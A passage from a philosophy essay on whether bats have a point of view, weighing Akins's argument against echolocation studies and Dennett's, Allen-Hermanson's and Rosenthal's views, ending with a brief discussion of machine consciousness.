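If a bat drops old measurements, as Akins suggested, it should lose track of an insect that passes behind a leaf. Salles, Diebold and Moss (2020), in *Echolocating bats accumulate information from acoustic snapshots to predict auditory object motion*, tested a similar case with big brown bats. They moved a target across a bat's sonar range, recorded where the bat aimed its head and how often it called, and compared the results with mathematical models of tracking with and without prediction. The bats combined information from successive echoes to anticipate where the target would be. They kept tracking it when an obstacle hid it for part of its path, and they called more often when it suddenly changed speed.

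This is the most direct evidence against Akins's account of sonar. The bats acted on the position of something that was returning no echoes, so at least for a short time they met the part of Strawson's second condition that requires a creature to stay aware of a thing it can't perceive. Following a hidden target takes only a stored position and speed, but a mechanism that stores these and updates them when they turn out wrong contains a small model of the target's movement, so it is no longer a control loop in Akins's sense.

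The experiment doesn't show that the bats could tell the same target from a duplicate, which Strawson's condition also requires. It also doesn't show that bats need prediction to catch insects. Moss and colleagues describe how a pursuer can intercept a target without prediction, by adjusting its heading and speed to keep the direction to the target constant. Engineers use the same method to guide missiles, so Dawkins's comparison of bats to guided missiles is accurate in this respect.

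Wild bats may keep track of more than one insect at a time. Sumiya, Fujioka and colleagues (2017), in *Coordinated Control of Acoustical Field of View and Flight in Three-Dimensional Space*, studied Japanese house bats that caught several insects less than a second and a half apart. While closing in on one insect, the bats also kept the next one inside their sonar beam. This doesn't fit easily with Akins's suggestion that a bat about to make a catch knows little more than its target's distance. However, some bats' beams are 40 to 60 degrees wide, so a second insect nearby could fall inside the beam without the bat aiming for it.

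### Finding the way home

Bats can also use sonar to find places far beyond its reach. Goldshtein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats*, caught wild Kuhl's pipistrelles in Israel, released them away from their roost and tracked them as they flew home. The team interfered with the bats' sight, smell and magnetic sense to find out which they needed. They found that the bats could work out where they were and navigate for several kilometres by sonar alone, though they did better when they could also see. SciTechDaily reports that the bats meandered at first, probably to gather information from the echoes around them, and then flew straight towards their destination.

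A bat whose sonar reaches a few metres can't use it to find a roost several kilometres away, so these bats must have remembered a large area and recognised parts of it. This makes them much less limited than Akins's title suggests, but it is harder to say whether they remembered objects.

Bats would have trouble picking out objects in a bush. Vanderelst, Steckel and colleagues (2016), in *Place recognition using batlike sonar*, estimate that a bat's hearing merges echoes that arrive within about 200 microseconds of each other, or 3.4 centimetres of depth. The sonar beam also spreads as it travels. If the beam is 45 degrees wide, the echoes that merge at 7.8 metres come from more than a cubic metre of space, which would contain many leaves in a bush.

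They proposed that bats recognise a place by its echo signature, meaning the pattern of loud and soft echoes that follows a call. To test whether this could work, they took a loudspeaker and 31 microphones to 102 positions in two Bristol parks and one in Israel, and recorded echoes from 217 directions at each. They ran the recordings through a model of a bat's hearing and measured how often a computer could match a noisy version of a signature to the right original. The computer succeeded 99 per cent of the time along a line through vegetation in one of the Bristol parks, and 82 per cent along a path lined with boulders in Israel. It almost always failed in open parkland, because too few echoes came back.

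The signatures also changed gradually, over an average of 0.89 metres, as the equipment moved away from a given spot. A bat passing slightly to one side of a familiar place might therefore still recognise it. The study used no live bats, so it shows only that the echoes contain enough information for this method.

*BatSLAM* (Steckel and Peremans 2013) had already described a robot that mapped offices by sonar without interpreting its readings as individual objects. The pipistrelles might have a similar map, made up of places and the routes between them, with no trees or buildings on it. It would still be a lasting record of a world that extends beyond what the bat can currently hear. It would include places where unheard things could be, which Strawson's purely auditory creature lacked. So even a map without objects would make it more plausible that the bat has a point of view.

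Bats may still work out the layout of their surroundings. *SonoNERFs* (2024) presents a computer method that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from sonar echoes, so echoes can contain enough information for this. As with the simpler models, the method's success doesn't show that bats do it the same way.

In 2016, Vanderelst and colleagues suggested an experiment to decide between the two possibilities. Researchers would play a bat the echoes of a complicated virtual scene, then those of its mirror image. The mirror image swaps left and right but keeps everything at the same distance, so the two signatures should match. Only a bat that had worked out the layout, rather than relying on signatures, should be able to tell the scenes apart.

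## What the argument shows about subjective character, and how Dennett used it

If researchers ran the mirror-image experiment and the bats told the two scenes apart, that would be good evidence that bats represent the layout of their surroundings, and a setback for Akins. But whether the bats passed or failed, Nagel could say that a complete account of what a bat represents might still omit how its experience feels to the bat.

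### The look of a messy office

Akins answered this reply in *A bat without qualities?*, the companion essay she published in the same year. She doubted that we understand the division between what experience represents, which science can describe, and its qualitative character, or felt quality, which science can't. The division, and with it the reply, is attractive because, according to the abstract in Simon Fraser University's *Recent Articles & Abstracts*, it is hard to see how any description, even by the person having an experience, could convey its feel to someone who had never had it. Akins admitted that when Nagel puts it this way, "the problem of understanding seems insuperable".

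The division seems easy in simple cases, such as hearing middle C or seeing a patch of red light on a white wall. Akins asks the reader to try it with the look of a messy office, with papers scattered over the desk. To isolate that look from what it represents, the reader has to take away the papers and the desk, and then their colours and shapes, because the experience represents these too. It is hard to say what would be left. It is no easier to imagine exactly the same look representing quite different things. Akins concludes that we have "no inkling how to pull them apart".

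Seeing the red patch also represents that part of the wall is red, which counts against the objection that the patch is a clear example and enough on its own to establish the division. Perhaps we think we can strip away what the experience represents only because it represents so little.

Akins concluded only that if we can't say what the purely qualitative part of an experience would be, we have little reason to think we know what a full science of the bat would leave out, though it might still leave something out.

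In *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, Allen-Hermanson agrees that an experience always seems to be an experience *of* something, although he notes that some philosophers deny this. But he replies that two things can be inseparable without one being reducible to the other. For example, nobody can picture a shape without a size, but knowing a thing's shape doesn't tell you its size. Similarly, we might be unable to imagine the feel of an echo apart from what it represents, and still be unable to work out the feel from what it represents.

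Allen-Hermanson's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the messy office shows that qualitative character is just representation. It is less effective against Akins's modest conclusion that we can't be sure science would leave something out, because it shows only that science might.

Allen-Hermanson also considers a reply from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who asks why understanding a theory of an experience should give anyone that experience. A complete understanding of pregnancy doesn't make people pregnant, and a complete understanding of smell needn't make them smell mint. He answers that someone who has never been pregnant can still grasp every concept in the explanation of pregnancy, but perhaps nobody can grasp the concept of how mint smells without having smelled it, or at least being able to imagine it. If so, a person could know the whole neuroscience of smell and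 still lack a concept needed to understand the experience.

For the bat, this would mean that physiology alone can't tell us what sonar is like. Yet Allen-Hermanson's conclusion is more hopeful than Nagel's. He thinks that echolocation is a form of hearing, and that expert human echolocators have auditory experiences, if odd ones, that could give us some idea of the bat's. Research like Akins's would still be useful, because we need to know how closely the human skill resembles the bat's before relying on the comparison.

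### Whether Akins changed the subject

More broadly, Allen-Hermanson complains that Akins replaced Nagel's topic with another. He distinguishes two ambitions for neuroscience. The weaker is to discover which information an animal's nervous system handles, and so find limits on what the animal could experience. The stronger is to answer the philosophical questions about consciousness, or to transform them until they no longer seem puzzling. He thinks Akins's work supports only the weaker ambition, which Nagel never opposed.

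Her closing pages largely support him. On page 152 she regretted "how very little insight into the bat's subjective state was gained", and on page 154 she accepted that her work left open whether bats have any experience. She blamed the immaturity of the sciences. Researchers did not yet know how to tell a neuron's signal from noise, how to get from single neurons to larger groups of them, or how to combine many partly overlapping descriptions of what an animal can and can't detect.

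That explains why she could say so little about what the bat represents. It is a weaker excuse for saying so little about how the bat's experience feels, because if Nagel is right, a mature neuroscience would have the same trouble. Akins can expect more research to help with his question only if representation and feeling are as hard to separate as she says. "What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?" therefore depends on her essay about the messy office.

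### Dennett's challenge to Nagel

Dennett was drawing on Akins before either of these essays appeared. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he credits her with an argument from 1990. It grants Nagel that a bat's experiences have some inner quality that research can't reach, and supposes that a person somehow became acquainted with it. If she knew nothing about how the bat's perception and behaviour fit together, she still wouldn't know what it is like to be a bat. This seems right. It shows that the inner quality can't be all that Nagel was asking about, though it doesn't show that the structure of perception is all of it either.

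Dennett turned this kind of research into a game in which one player describes an animal's experience and the other tries to find a mistake. If the first says that Bambi is admiring an orange sunset, the second replies that deer don't distinguish orange. If the first says that Billy the bat perceives an eagle swooping at him with its feathers spread, the second asks how far away the eagle is, since sonar works only over a few metres. The first player then revises the story to put the eagle within two metres, and the second needs an experiment to find out whether a bat can tell spread feathers from closed ones by sonar. Dennett proposed that we provisionally accept any story in which the second player finds no mistake, as we do with one another's accounts of our experiences.

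But more than one story could fit the evidence. The echo from a furry moth might feel to the bat like a sound or, as Dawkins had suggested, like a colour. If the bat makes the same discriminations in both stories, no experiment of this kind will distinguish between them. Nagel would say that at most one is true, while Dennett would deny that there is any further fact to get right.

In his 1993 reply, Dennett called this general approach the positive theme of Akins's essay. He pointed out that much of what it is like to be something is a matter of information, such as how near objects hide far ones and distant objects look blurred. He challenged Nagel to name an interesting subjective fact that research like Akins's would never pin down, admitting that he was trying to shift the burden of proof.

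Nagel's obvious answer is the feel of the echo, but Dennett would not count this as a fact unless it made some difference that research could detect. Elsewhere in the reply he gives his view as a slogan: "Once you've explained everything that happens, you've explained everything." He compares a zombie, a being physically identical to a person but without consciousness, to a "zagnet", which is physically identical to a magnet but isn't one, and he thinks both ideas are absurd. Readers will reject Nagel's answer if they agree with Dennett about zombies and accept it if they don't, and nothing in Akins's research on bats would change their minds.

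### The bat with no one to tell its story

Dennett found a second, more striking theme in the essay, that there may be nothing it is like to be a bat. He compared the bat to the plant at Oak Ridge that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. Thousands of workers there made timely and appropriate adjustments to a complicated process without knowing they were enriching anything. A bat's brain might likewise control a hunt even though no part of the brain represents what the whole animal is doing. The comparison shows how much a system can do without an overview, but it doesn't show that the system lacks one, since some people in charge of the bomb project did know what the plant was for.

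Dennett then took up Akins's remark that she could have told a different wing-flapper story about each area of the bat's cortex. He thought the same was true of human brains, where many things go on at once and don't all come together in one place. In his view, one of these stories counts as a person's own, roughly, because it is the one the person will tell if asked. A bat can't tell any, so he saw no basis, apart from tradition, for supposing that one of the stories about its brain describes what it is like to be the bat.

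Dennett's argument goes well beyond Akins's. She took no position on whether it is like anything to be a bat, and her doubts about the bat's point of view rested on its apparent failure to represent objects. The finding that big brown bats kept following a target behind an obstacle is a problem for her argument, but Dennett's would hold even if bats recognised every moth as an individual, because they still couldn't report it.

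Even so, Dennett did not conclude that bats lack experience. Information from sonar could go straight to the wings and also reach some "higher level" in the bat, just as people can walk without thinking about it but also become conscious of walking. He asked whether bats have such a level and what it does for them, and he expected researchers to find out by studying bats from the outside. If a lack of language settled the question, they would have no need to investigate it, so his argument about stories is better taken as a reason to stop presuming that bats have a single perspective than as a reason to think they lack one.

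### What Dennett conceded

Akins also made Dennett reconsider one of his own methods, the intentional stance, in which one predicts a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He had thought this useful for bats because it lets researchers describe what the bat's brain has to do before they know how it does it. He now saw that the description might be wrong. A researcher who says that the bat believes the moth is on its left has already credited the bat with an idea of a particular moth. She may then search the brain for whatever keeps track of moths, when the bat needs only a reading of direction.

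Dennett regretted neglecting his own distinction between beliefs and opinions, which could have helped. Beliefs, in his broad sense, are states that guide behaviour, and animals have many. Opinions are sentences that a person has committed to as true. A polar bear can deal with snow perfectly well, but Dennett thought it could not think *that snow is white*.

Dennett's concession was limited. He was "not yet persuaded" that thinner versions of our concepts fail to fit simpler animals. He also thought Akins had exaggerated the distance between her idea of a perceptual world and his idea of a notional world, which is the world as a creature's internal states represent it. He wrote in a note that a notional world might contain no individual things that the creature could recognise again. In that case, he wrote, it would be easier to create a virtual reality for bats than for people, since a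 simulation would only have to get the right properties in the right places.

In *Animal Consciousness: What Matters and Why* (1995), Dennett proposed that we first develop a theory of human consciousness and then see "which features of that account apply to which animals, and why" (quoted in Rosenthal, *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*). Allen-Hermanson reports that Akins's work led Dennett to expect large changes in how we think about animal minds.

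### Whether language matters

It makes sense to start with creatures that talk because, as Rosenthal says, sincere reports are our best evidence about which of a person's mental states are conscious. But this shows only that the bat's experience is harder to investigate, because bats can't give reports. Dennett's argument about stories needs the stronger claim that telling a story makes it the teller's own.

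Dennett's earlier book, *Consciousness Explained*, contains a good counterexample in its discussion of deaf people who have never learned a spoken or signed language. He believes their minds are severely limited, but he takes for granted that they are conscious. If he is right, a creature can have a perspective without being able to describe it. He could answer that their brains evolved for language, but it is hard to see how an ability they have never used could make one story about their brains the right one.

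In the same book, Dennett denies that language turns on "some special inner light". He grants animals without language a kind of consciousness, though a "dramatically truncated" one. A bat can't wonder whether it is Friday, or even whether it is a bat. He also rejects the assumption that everything either has consciousness or completely lacks it. This position seems more reasonable than the one he suggested in 1993. Rosenthal, however, thinks Dennett's theory implies that animals are probably never in conscious mental states, and he considers that conclusion unfounded.

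Even without language, the need to choose between actions could make one story the bat's own. A bat has only one body, so it sometimes has to choose between chasing another moth and going back to its pup. To choose well, it has to combine information about its hunger, its surroundings and the way home. Information that affects this choice is more plausibly part of the bat's perspective than information that only adjusts a muscle in its ear. The lack of language is therefore a good reason to doubt that bats have regrets or grand plans, but not that they have a point of view.

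### Why the answer depends on a theory of consciousness

Even a bat with a point of view in Akins's sense might not be conscious. Settling which creatures or systems are conscious at all (the distribution question) needs further argument. Nagel relied on the fact that bats are mammals, with bodies and behaviour in some ways like ours. Allen-Hermanson finds this plausible but points out that nobody knows how much similarity is enough, or which similarities count.

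Rosenthal explains why studying behaviour won't settle the question by itself. He argues that behaviour reveals what a mental state represents, but that a state with the same content can be conscious or unconscious. For example, when experimenters flash a picture and quickly follow it with another, people may deny seeing the first even though it affects what they do next. In the dispute over Akins, experiments proving that bats represent moths as lasting objects would therefore show what some of the bat's states are about, but not whether those states are conscious.

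Rosenthal therefore agrees with Dennett that we have to apply our best theory. The philosophers Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo are wary of this because they count 22 theories. Rosenthal replies that few of these are serious contenders and that disagreement doesn't show a theory to be false. He is right, but the serious contenders can still give different answers about the same bat. A bat that uses what it knows about a moth to steer, remember and choose would probably count as conscious on the theory Allen-Hermanson prefers, which depends on how widely such information is available. On Rosenthal's own theory, a mental state is conscious only if the creature has a suitable thought about being in that state, and following a moth behind a leaf is no evidence of such a thought. Rosenthal thinks that some animals do have conscious states and proposes a way to test for them, although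 many people take theories like his to rule out consciousness in most animals.

### Machines

The same gap appears with machines, since Nagel's imagined robot would have a person's functional states but no experience. Dennett treated bats and chess computers alike, as systems toward which one can usefully take the intentional stance. He accepted that the computer's world is very limited, since it can't cheat or lose on purpose to cheer up a friend. But he thought the intentional stance would work just as well for a robot that gathers firewood.

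Following Akins's method, we would first ask what such a machine can detect and represent, and then whether anything brings that information together. Strawson's conditions are of limited help here. A chess program has to treat two identical rooks differently if one has left its corner and come back, because the rules no longer allow castling with that rook. The program therefore distinguishes between identical things in a small way, but few people would say that this gives it a point of view.

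Dennett's storytelling test also works badly for machines. Chatbots can now describe their experiences in the first person if asked, but they learned to do this from human writing, so the description may have little to do with how the system works inside. Akins's approach is better here because it involves studying the internal organisation directly.

If this research showed that a machine represents lasting objects and uses a single model of them in everything it does, then on Allen-Hermanson's preferred theory we would have a strong reason to think the machine is conscious. Someone who believes that consciousness depends on living tissue would disagree, and so might Rosenthal, unless the machine also had thoughts about its own states.
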